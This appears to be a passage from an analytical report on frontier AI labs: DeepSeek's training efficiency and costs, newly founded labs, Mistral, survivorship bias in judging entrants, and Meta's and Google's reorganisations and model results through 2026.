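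The second technique shrinks the model's working memory. To choose the next token, a model looks back at all the earlier ones, a process called attention. For each earlier token it keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in each layer. V3 has 128 parallel attention units per layer, and each would normally store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value:

standard storage: 128 × (128 + 128) = 32,768 numbers per token per layer

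compressed storage: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer

DeepSeek trains the model to compress each token's keys and values into 512 numbers per layer, from which it can recover what it needs. Another 64 numbers record the token's position. The full keys and values would take up 57 times as much memory. Over all 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a document of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. The chips can therefore serve many more users at once, so the compression saves more on inference than on training.

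The third technique is low-precision arithmetic. Labs usually trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips can multiply about twice as fast. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so small quantities may get rounded to zero. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one large value couldn't reduce the precision of all the others, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

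A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 shows which savings mattered most in training. The largest Llama model has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token.

| | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Arithmetic (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.7 million (H800) | 30.8 million (H100) |
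| FLOP per chip-hour | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

V3 beat the Llama model on most of DeepSeek's tests with less than a tenth of the chip-hours. The two labs got almost the same amount of arithmetic out of each chip per hour, so nearly all of V3's advantage in training came from doing less arithmetic, which the mixture of experts made possible. Slow communication between chips probably offset the speed gained from 8-bit numbers, because sending tokens to experts on different chips creates a lot of traffic and the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has slower connections.

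### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million. Many newspapers took this as the price of building a leading model, and it contributed to a large fall in American technology shares in January 2025. The figure comes from a simple calculation with an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
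|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The pretraining hours correspond to 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek says in the report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the cost of acquiring data, and any failed runs. DeepSeek owned its chips, so the $2 an hour is an estimated rental price, not what it spent on hardware. V3's post-training also used answers from one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose development isn't in the total.

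Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the experiments cost. Denain and Wu found that final runs took between 10% and 23% of development compute at three other labs. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V3's development compute would have cost between about $24 million and $56 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed those numbers, and they cover much more than one model.

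Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued at the time that V3 was a real achievement but roughly in line with how quickly training costs were falling across the industry. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but his comparison is fairer than the one many commentators made between the cost of V3's final training run and another lab's entire budget.

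### DeepSeek from R1 to V4.1

DeepSeek followed V3 with R1 in January 2025, 18 months after the company began. DeepSeek (2026) lists updates to both models during 2025, but no further major model until a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, 16 months after V3.

V4-Pro's pretraining took about three times as much computation as V3's. DeepSeek hasn't published the cost, but at V3's speed and rental price it would have taken 7.9 million chip-hours, or about $16 million, again excluding experiments. V4 also compresses attention further. As well as storing fewer numbers for each token, it merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries. For very long inputs, it needs about a tenth of the memory that V3.2 did.

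DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Pro on 13 August, with much better performance as an agent, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). It had told customers to expect the release in mid-July. It had also said it would charge double at peak hours, as reported in *AI丨DeepSeek V4「滿血版」將發布* by the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. A million output tokens from V4-Pro would cost $0.87 normally and $1.74 at peak hours. Power companies also charge more at peak hours when they can't meet all the demand at once, so DeepSeek was probably short of chips for inference.

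DeepSeek, which started with a hedge fund's spare hardware, has also begun to build its own infrastructure. In April 2026 it advertised its first jobs in data-centre operations, for a site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, designed to work with Chinese chips, according to DoNews' *DeepSeekV4*.

Its newest models come from the smaller Flash line, most recently V4.1-Flash, which it updated on 17 October. One independent comparison comes from a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gave models ten hours to speed up 69 of the low-level programs that run on AI chips. The results appear in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026):

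| Model | Developer | Average tasks solved, out of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 60 |
| V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 55.25 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 54.25 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 50.25 |

DeepSeek's small model solved 88% as many tasks as OpenAI's flagship. Moonshot, another Chinese company founded in 2023, did better than DeepSeek. This is only one test, on a kind of programming that labs with few chips have practised a lot.

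### Famous founders, few models

Many well-known researchers have left the large labs since 2024 to start their own. Kahn (2026) calls these companies "neolabs" in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Investors have given several of them more than $1 billion before they had a product. None has yet released a general model that matches those of the leading labs, though some are not trying to.

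| Lab | Started | Latest model | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Inkling 2 Mini, November 2026 | AI that people can adapt to their own purposes |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None | A single product, safe superintelligence |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Beam, 2026 | Leading open-weight models made in America |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | None | Superintelligence through reinforcement learning |
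| Discovery Loop | 2026 | None | Automating machine-learning experiments |

Thinking Machines Lab has published the most. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it with several former colleagues and raised $2 billion in its first funding round. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune existing models. Some of its founders left early. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

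Its first model came out in July 2026, 17 months after the company started, which is also how long DeepSeek took to release V3. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. But Thinking Machines Lab said Inkling wasn't the strongest model available, even among open-weight ones. In October Inkling scored 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI. The lab had the money and people to carry out a large pretraining run, so Inkling's weakness was probably in the data, the design or the post-training.

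The next release, Inkling 2 Small in November, supports that guess. It scored 31 with only 17 billion active parameters. The company credits improvements at every stage, including one large reinforcement learning run with hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. The model is much closer to other labs' open-weight models in programming than its overall score suggests. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it solved 72.1% of the tasks, compared with 77.0% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and 68.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

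The index is also an imperfect measure of Thinking Machines Lab's goals. The lab sells a service for adapting models, so a customer may prefer a model that is easy to fine-tune to one that scores higher. It has also used chips on a small model, when a lab chasing the highest possible score would have had better uses for them. The lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes this model, its latest release, which is small enough for a laptop and runs its middle layers three times per token to get more reasoning out of fewer parameters.

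Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, and Gross later left for Meta. The company plans to release nothing until it has a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It had about 20 employees in early 2025. CTech reports that it has raised more than $3 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Nvidia's investment in July 2026 may explain some of the difference.

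Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025 that his company was less short of compute than it looked. He argued that larger labs use most of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in total compute. The accounts of Z.ai, MiniMax and Anthropic support the first part of this argument. The research gap can still be very large, and in July 2026 Sutskever said his research was ready for a much bigger computer. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its new chips would give Sutskever's company about ten times as much compute.

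Globes reported in August that a first model might be close, but none had appeared by October, according to FutureSearch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the research after seeing it privately. Nvidia has invested in the company and supplies its chips, so his praise isn't independent evidence.

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind before founding Reflection AI. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion to build an American alternative to open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Of the start-ups covered here, Reflection AI has the goal closest to that of an ordinary frontier lab. According to FutureSearch, it has about 320 employees, more than the roughly 270 people in research and engineering on DeepSeek's V4 list. FutureSearch also judges Reflection AI's first model to be far behind the best open models.

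David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is taking a different approach, based on his view that systems can reach superintelligence mainly by learning from their own trial and error. Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, which learned to play the board game Go better than any person. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in Europe, and Kahn reports that it added six senior people as "cofounders" in September, four of them from DeepMind. If Silver is right, the company might not produce a competitive chatbot before it reaches its goal, so readers can't infer much about its progress from the lack of one.

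Discovery Loop is younger still. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all previously in senior positions at Google, want to automate the cycle of proposing, running and interpreting machine-learning experiments. A system that did this could be worth a lot to the existing labs even if Discovery Loop never trained a general model of its own. In October the company had one job posting, for a small team working in one place.

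### Mistral's early lead

Mistral is old enough to show how a promising entrant can fall back. Arthur Mensch, from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, founded it in April 2023. Lample and Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model, so they had recent experience of training large language models. The company raised €105 million within weeks and released a good small model that September.

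In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most tests with only 13 billion active parameters. Two months later, ten months after its founding, the company described Mistral Large as second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. DeepSeek released R1 about a year after that.

Mistral has become a substantial business, but its models have lost ground, partly because its budget grew more slowly than its rivals'. It used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips for Mistral Large 3, in December 2025, while xAI had some 615,000 H100-equivalents. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 weaker chips, so a shortage of compute can't be the whole explanation. Mistral also spent more of its effort on customers. It sells to European companies and governments that want an alternative to American suppliers, and many of them care more about control over their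 data, or a low price, than about the strongest model. In September 2025 it raised another €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-making machines.

### The labs that never arrived

xAI took 28 months to reach the frontier and DeepSeek took 18, but people study these two labs because they succeeded, so their times don't show how likely a new lab is to catch up as quickly. Suppose 20 labs start, four reach the frontier after two years, and 16 never do. Someone who studied only the four would conclude that entry takes two years, although a new lab would have a one-in-five chance of reaching the frontier in that time.

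A better approach is to take all the labs that started at about the same time and see what became of them. Seven well-known companies set out to build general language models in 2023:

| Lab | Country | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | Briefly led a major index in 2025, near the top again in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | Within months of the frontier since 2025 |
| Moonshot | China | Close to the leaders in 2026 |
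| Mistral | France | Close in early 2024, further behind since |
| StepFun | China | Still training general models, without leading |
| 01.AI | China | Gave up training its largest models in early 2025 |
| Baichuan | China | Turned to medical AI |

Three of the seven labs are at or near the frontier. That surprisingly high share almost certainly overstates how often new labs get that far, because the list includes only labs that attracted enough money and attention to be remembered.

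The record is worse if it includes start-ups founded in 2022. Inflection, founded that year, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, one of the largest of its time. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. But it had few paying customers, and less than two weeks after the announcement Microsoft hired most of its staff. That summer, Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, another start-up from 2022, whose founders had come from Google and OpenAI.

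It is too early to count the newest labs as successes or failures. Thinking Machines Lab is 22 months old and Ineffable Intelligence is 13 months old, both younger than xAI was when it released Grok 4. Counting them as failures would make entry look harder than it is, and leaving out Inflection makes it look easier. Safe Superintelligence, at 30 months, has had longer than xAI or DeepSeek needed to catch up, but it chose not to release anything in the meantime.

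The same bias affects explanations of success. DeepSeek's young staff and loose organisation might have helped it, but testing this would require checking whether 01.AI and Baichuan worked differently. Rapid construction helped xAI get its chips early, yet Inflection also ordered a huge cluster early. xAI and DeepSeek both had a wealthy founder who could keep paying for research while customers were scarce. Inflection depended on outside investors, and it broke up within two weeks of announcing its best model.

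## Case histories of reorganised labs: Meta and Google

Meta and Google already had resources that most start-ups must raise money to get: hundreds of thousands of AI chips, well-known researchers and billions of users. Both still fell behind smaller companies and reorganised their AI work several times in response. Meta went a year without releasing a major language model, then got close to the frontier again in 2026. Google took the lead in November 2025, lost it, and briefly held it again in the autumn of 2026.

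### Why Llama 4 disappointed

Meta's Llama models were the best-known American open-weight models when the company released Llama 4 in April 2025. Critics widely panned Llama 4, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta had entered a special version of one model, Maverick, in Chatbot Arena, where it came second. When the site tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. Kahn reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

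Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A Meta executive denied this at the time. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's research lab FAIR, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different tests. He said Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had just left Meta on poor terms with its new AI leadership, but his account of the tests matches what the company admitted.

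Some of the reported causes were technical. Llama 4 answered immediately, while OpenAI and DeepSeek already had models that reasoned at length before answering. In July 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis also described several mistakes in training Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which had about 2 trillion parameters.

To save computation, Meta's engineers divided long texts into blocks, and in most layers each token had access only to earlier tokens in its own block. A token just after a boundary therefore had no access to the previous sentence in those layers, which makes it harder for a model to follow a long argument.

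Partway through training, they also changed how the model assigned tokens to experts. At first, each expert received the tokens that scored highest for it in a large batch. This gives each expert an equal number of tokens, but a finished model generates text one token at a time, so it has no such batch to choose from.

SemiAnalysis added that Meta had switched to data from its own web crawler mid-run, and that no leader had chosen between competing research directions. Its sources were anonymous. Still, Meta never released Behemoth, and it had used Behemoth's outputs to train Maverick, so faults in the larger model could have weakened the smaller one.

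A chip shortage is a less likely cause. Zuckerberg said in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, about 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies other companies with human-made training data. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion, but Meta also got Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer. Soon after the deal, Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, moved to end or reduce their work with the company.

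Wang had built a data business and had never led a frontier training run. To fill that gap, Meta used the large pay offers described earlier to hire researchers from other labs. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI and became chief scientist of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL).

In August, Wang divided MSL into four groups, as Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* describes:

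| Group | Leader | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Large language models |
| FAIR | Robert Fergus | Long-term research |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Putting models and research into consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Infrastructure for Meta's AI work |

The press counted this as Meta's fourth AI reorganisation in six months. It dissolved AGI Foundations, a group set up only in May to develop the Llama models. The new structure resembled the one Nathan Lambert recommends, with a small core modelling team and long-term research outside it.

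In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs at MSL, which left a little under 3,000. FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure lost people, but TBD Lab did not. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR who lost his job, said his group had put aside its own work early that year to help rescue Llama 4. So FAIR's researchers had already lost some of their freedom when Meta promised to protect it under the new structure.

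LeCun, who had been reporting to the 28-year-old Wang, announced in November that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. He wanted to start a company to build AI that could learn how the physical world works. He had argued for years that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, while Meta was staking more and more on them.

In March 2026, Meta put some of its AI work outside Wang's control by creating an Applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reported to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. An internal memo called the organisation's work a "data engine" for improving Meta's models. Kahn says many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bets. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that some of the engineers drafted into the unit found the data work mind-numbing and that staff felt "whiplashed" by the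 reorganisation.

### What Muse Spark achieved

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, after what Meta described as nine months of rebuilding. Meta kept the model small to test the new methods before training larger ones. It also kept the weights private, ending its policy of releasing its main models openly, although Zuckerberg promised more open models later.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best competing score |
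|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 52 | 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 47 | 57 (GPT-5.4) |
| Difficult exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 39.9% | 44.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 89.5% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Health questions (HealthBench Hard) | 42.8% | 40.1% (GPT-5.4) |

Artificial Analysis measured the first three results, and Meta published the other two. Muse Spark came fourth on the main index, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was much weaker at coding, and Meta admitted it also trailed on long agentic tasks. It did best in health, where Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data.

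The model also used relatively few tokens to complete the main index, about 59 million compared with 158 million for Opus 4.6 and 116 million for GPT-5.4. Meta's engineers did this by penalising long reasoning during reinforcement learning. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to reach the same answers in fewer steps, and then lengthened its reasoning again to solve harder problems.

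Meta's most important claim was about training compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the new pretraining methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to their results, and calculated how much compute each recipe would need to reach the same performance. Maverick had 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion training tokens, so by the usual rule:

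6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the claim is right, the new methods would need less than 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP to do as well. The saving is in the pretraining compute needed to reach a particular level of performance, so it doesn't mean that Muse Spark itself took a tenth as much compute to train.

The comparison makes the rebuild look somewhat better than it was, because Maverick was a weak model for its time. Meta could have gained much of the tenfold saving by adopting methods that other labs already used. Meta also says its methods beat those behind the leading base models "available for comparison", but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let outsiders examine their latest pretrained models. The claim is therefore good evidence that Meta fixed its own training but only weak evidence that it overtook its main rivals.

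### The larger Muse models

Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Weiss reports that it still trailed the flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that by September, Muse Spark 1.3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index with 62 points, behind two Claude models. Only Meta's partners could use the version that Artificial Analysis tested.

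Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full came out on 12 October. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Artificial Analysis had made its index harder, so the drop from 62 to 56 doesn't mean Meta's models got worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, fell from 57 in April to 30 at the end of September.

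Wonder Full was available only to subscribers to Meta's coding tool. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), the ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44 on the next version of the index, which the firm introduced in late October, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. Their running costs were similar, at $6.95 per task for Muse Wonder and $7.76 for Carbon. On a test of office work, however, Muse Wonder beat Carbon by 50 rating points.

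Meta's newer small model, Muse Ember, is more competitive on price. It scored 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task. A company that wants to put an assistant in apps used by billions of people may benefit more from a cheap model than from a slightly higher ranking.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the company's overhaul to 14 months earlier and reports that Meta trained the models at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta also compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Wonder Full on tasks representing skills that post-training had targeted and on unfamiliar tasks. At the same score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones, which Meta attributes to its larger and stronger base model. Meta chose the tasks itself, but the result suggests that part of its later progress came from bigger pretraining runs, which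 need more chips.

### Merging Brain and DeepMind

Google's two main AI groups worked largely apart until 2023. Google Brain, in California, invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. DeepMind, in London, kept considerable independence after Google bought it in 2014. Both trained large language models, sometimes with very different designs.

Brain's PaLM, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and learned from 780 billion tokens. Only days earlier, DeepMind had published the Chinchilla result, which called for about 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM had fewer than 1.5. At DeepMind's ratio, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so:

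N = √(2.5 × 10²⁴ / 120) ≈ 145 billion

With the same compute, a single team that knew the Chinchilla rule could have trained a model about a quarter of PaLM's size on nearly four times as much text. That model would probably have been better, and much cheaper to run. This shows how two separate research programmes could leave one company with a weaker and more expensive model. It doesn't show that anyone ignored the result, because Brain had started PaLM before DeepMind published.

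OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 Google combined DeepMind and Google Brain as Google DeepMind. Google hoped to speed up its work and avoid falling behind, according to *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023). DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the combined group, and Jeff Dean, who had led Brain's parent division, became Google's chief scientist.

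Gemini was the combined lab's main project. Dean and DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals were its technical leads, and Noam Shazeer became the third after Google brought him back from Character.AI. Google kept moving related work into the lab, including model-building teams from Google Research in spring 2024 and the Gemini app team that October. The technical report for Gemini 2.5 credits about 3,000 people, so the project as a whole was large when Google returned to the frontier.

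Google also tied the lab more closely to its corporate leadership. In June 2025 it named Koray Kavukcuoglu as Google's chief AI architect, while he remained DeepMind's chief technology officer. In the new role he reported directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, 31 months after the merger, and took first place on Chatbot Arena and the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Hassabis credited a culture of calculated risks and faster releases, according to Fortune (2026). Pichai has credited the merger and Google's early investment in its own AI chips, according to Particle.news' *Pichai Reaffirms Google’s AI-First Vision and Foresees AI Companion for Future CEOs*. Vinyals said at the time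 that the model improved because of better pretraining and post-training, an explanation too general to rule out much.

### Google's slide in 2026

Google's lead didn't last long, but general rankings didn't show the problem at first. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Its weak point was coding, which customers were starting to pay a lot for. That same month, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a more powerful model. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters article reprinted in The Business Times, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster.

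By the end of September, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a new model above its cheaper Flash line. The Business Times reported that Google delayed its next flagship by two months because internal tests showed that the model still trailed competitors in areas such as coding.

Several senior researchers left during the wait. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shazeer went to OpenAI and John Jumper went to Anthropic within a week of each other in June. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Losing the AlphaFold researchers hurt DeepMind's science, but their exits are weaker evidence about Gemini than Shazeer's, because he helped lead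 it.

### The changes of 5 August

On 5 August, Pichai announced that Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind as a senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and planned to spend more time on drug discovery. Pichai and Hassabis published their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

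Dean left the same day after 27 years. *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* (Jungco, 2026) reports that several other senior engineers went with him to start Discovery Loop. They included Vinyals, so all three of Gemini's technical leads had left within two months. Google invested in the new company. The day after Dean left, managers told staff that some teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google itself, according to Reuters' sources.

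People disagreed about how much had changed. The Financial Times, which spoke to 12 people familiar with Google, described a transfer of control from London to California. 凤凰网's *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026), a Chinese report on the newspaper's findings, says Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters the year before and worked at a desk next to Brin's. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran DeepMind day to day. Hassabis's message supports Peers, since he wrote that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been running Gemini "for a while".

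The change may matter more for research without an obvious product. Under Hassabis, DeepMind ran more research projects than its competitors. He also opposed some moves that might have brought in revenue or improved Alphabet's position in AI, according to 凤凰网's *外媒曝谷歌AI重组内幕* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting. His supporters inside Google denied that he neglected the business. The Financial Times' sources said his decision to give AlphaFold away had caused friction, and some DeepMind staff feared its research culture was ending.

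A Google spokesperson told Fortune that power was not shifting to California and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Outsiders can't yet check the promise of autonomy, because it would take several years of papers and projects to tell whether DeepMind had narrowed its research.

### How Gemini 4 has done

The delayed flagship arrived eight weeks later, and more models followed quickly:

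| Model | Date in 2026 | Index score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 53 (older version) | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 59 (version 5) | First |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 61 (version 5) | Third |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same version of the index. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, it solved 57%, a rise of 53 percentage points. Google had therefore fixed much of the weakness that delayed the release. But at first it offered both Argon and Carbon only to selected users.

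Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first overall and second on coding agents, behind Opus 5.5. Within three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had passed it. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon behind both models overall. But in coding, Neon scored 59, about level with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which both scored 58, and it cost roughly half as much per task or less. Neon was also available to the public from its first day.

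### Speed, control and disruption

Meta's recovery looks faster than Google's:

| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Time from main reorganisation | 10 months to Muse Spark, 16 to Muse Wonder Full | 31 months from the merger to Gemini 3 |
| Central control | Wang leads MSL, but a parallel data and engineering unit reports elsewhere | One chief for Gemini, research and the app, reporting to Pichai |
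| Disruption | About 600 job cuts, and a year between major models | Seven months without a flagship, and the loss of Gemini's technical leaders |
| Long-term research | FAIR survives, but with fewer staff and without its founder | Broader research than at competing labs, though some staff fear for it |

The times aren't directly comparable, partly because Google reached first place and Meta hasn't. Google had to merge two large organisations while releasing products, and it had competitive models well before Gemini 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro topped Chatbot Arena in March 2025, less than two years after the merger. Meta could abandon Llama and start again, and by mid-2025 it could read DeepSeek's detailed papers on mixture-of-experts models and reasoning.

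Meta and Google both moved towards central control, though Zuckerberg partly reversed this by creating Saba's unit. Central control helps when teams need to agree on a single model, but it makes the company depend more on the judgement of whoever is in charge. It would not have made a bad technical bet at Meta in 2024 any better.

Google's merger probably disrupted its work less, since most people kept their jobs and their projects. The departures in 2026 may do more damage, but the effects will take time to appear. Shazeer and Vinyals had already contributed to the design of models that Google released after they left, so Gemini 4 can't show how well the lab does without them.

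### Did reorganisation cause the recoveries?

Companies tend to reorganise when things are going unusually badly, and a lab in that position will often improve anyway. Suppose each of a lab's models were equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth, purely by luck, and the lab reorganised whenever a model came sixth. Its next model would rank higher five times out of six, even if reorganising had no effect.

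Unsuccessful reorganisations are also easy to forget, such as Meta's arrangement of May 2025, which lasted three months. Google's 2023 structure was broadly the same when Gemini 3 took the lead as when the next flagship model ran late, so it can't explain both outcomes.

The August changes at Google almost certainly came too late to explain Gemini 4's improvement. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, and post-training adds more time. Hassabis's message of 5 August already mentioned Gemini 4, and SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu was leading its development at the time. The new structure could have affected the final weeks of work or the decision to release. The improvement more likely came from Brin's push in April or from two more months of training.

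The 2023 merger is a more plausible cause of Google's recovery, because it ended the kind of duplication seen with PaLM and Chinchilla and put more of Google's chips behind a single model. But Google's computing capacity also grew greatly between 2023 and 2025. Alphabet plans to spend $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to press commentary collected in The Week's *Google* (2026). More chips can't fully explain the recovery either, since Google already had more than any other company when it fell behind in 2022.

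At Meta, the compute claim helps a little to separate the causes. More chips would let the company train a bigger model but wouldn't by themselves make each unit of compute ten times as effective. Better methods did that, and Meta had plenty of chips when it trained Llama 4 with worse methods. So the new staff, the new structure or both probably explain more of Muse Spark than new data centres do. More chips could still have helped indirectly, by letting researchers test more ideas. In Meta's own comparison, the larger base models account for more of Muse Wonder's performance.

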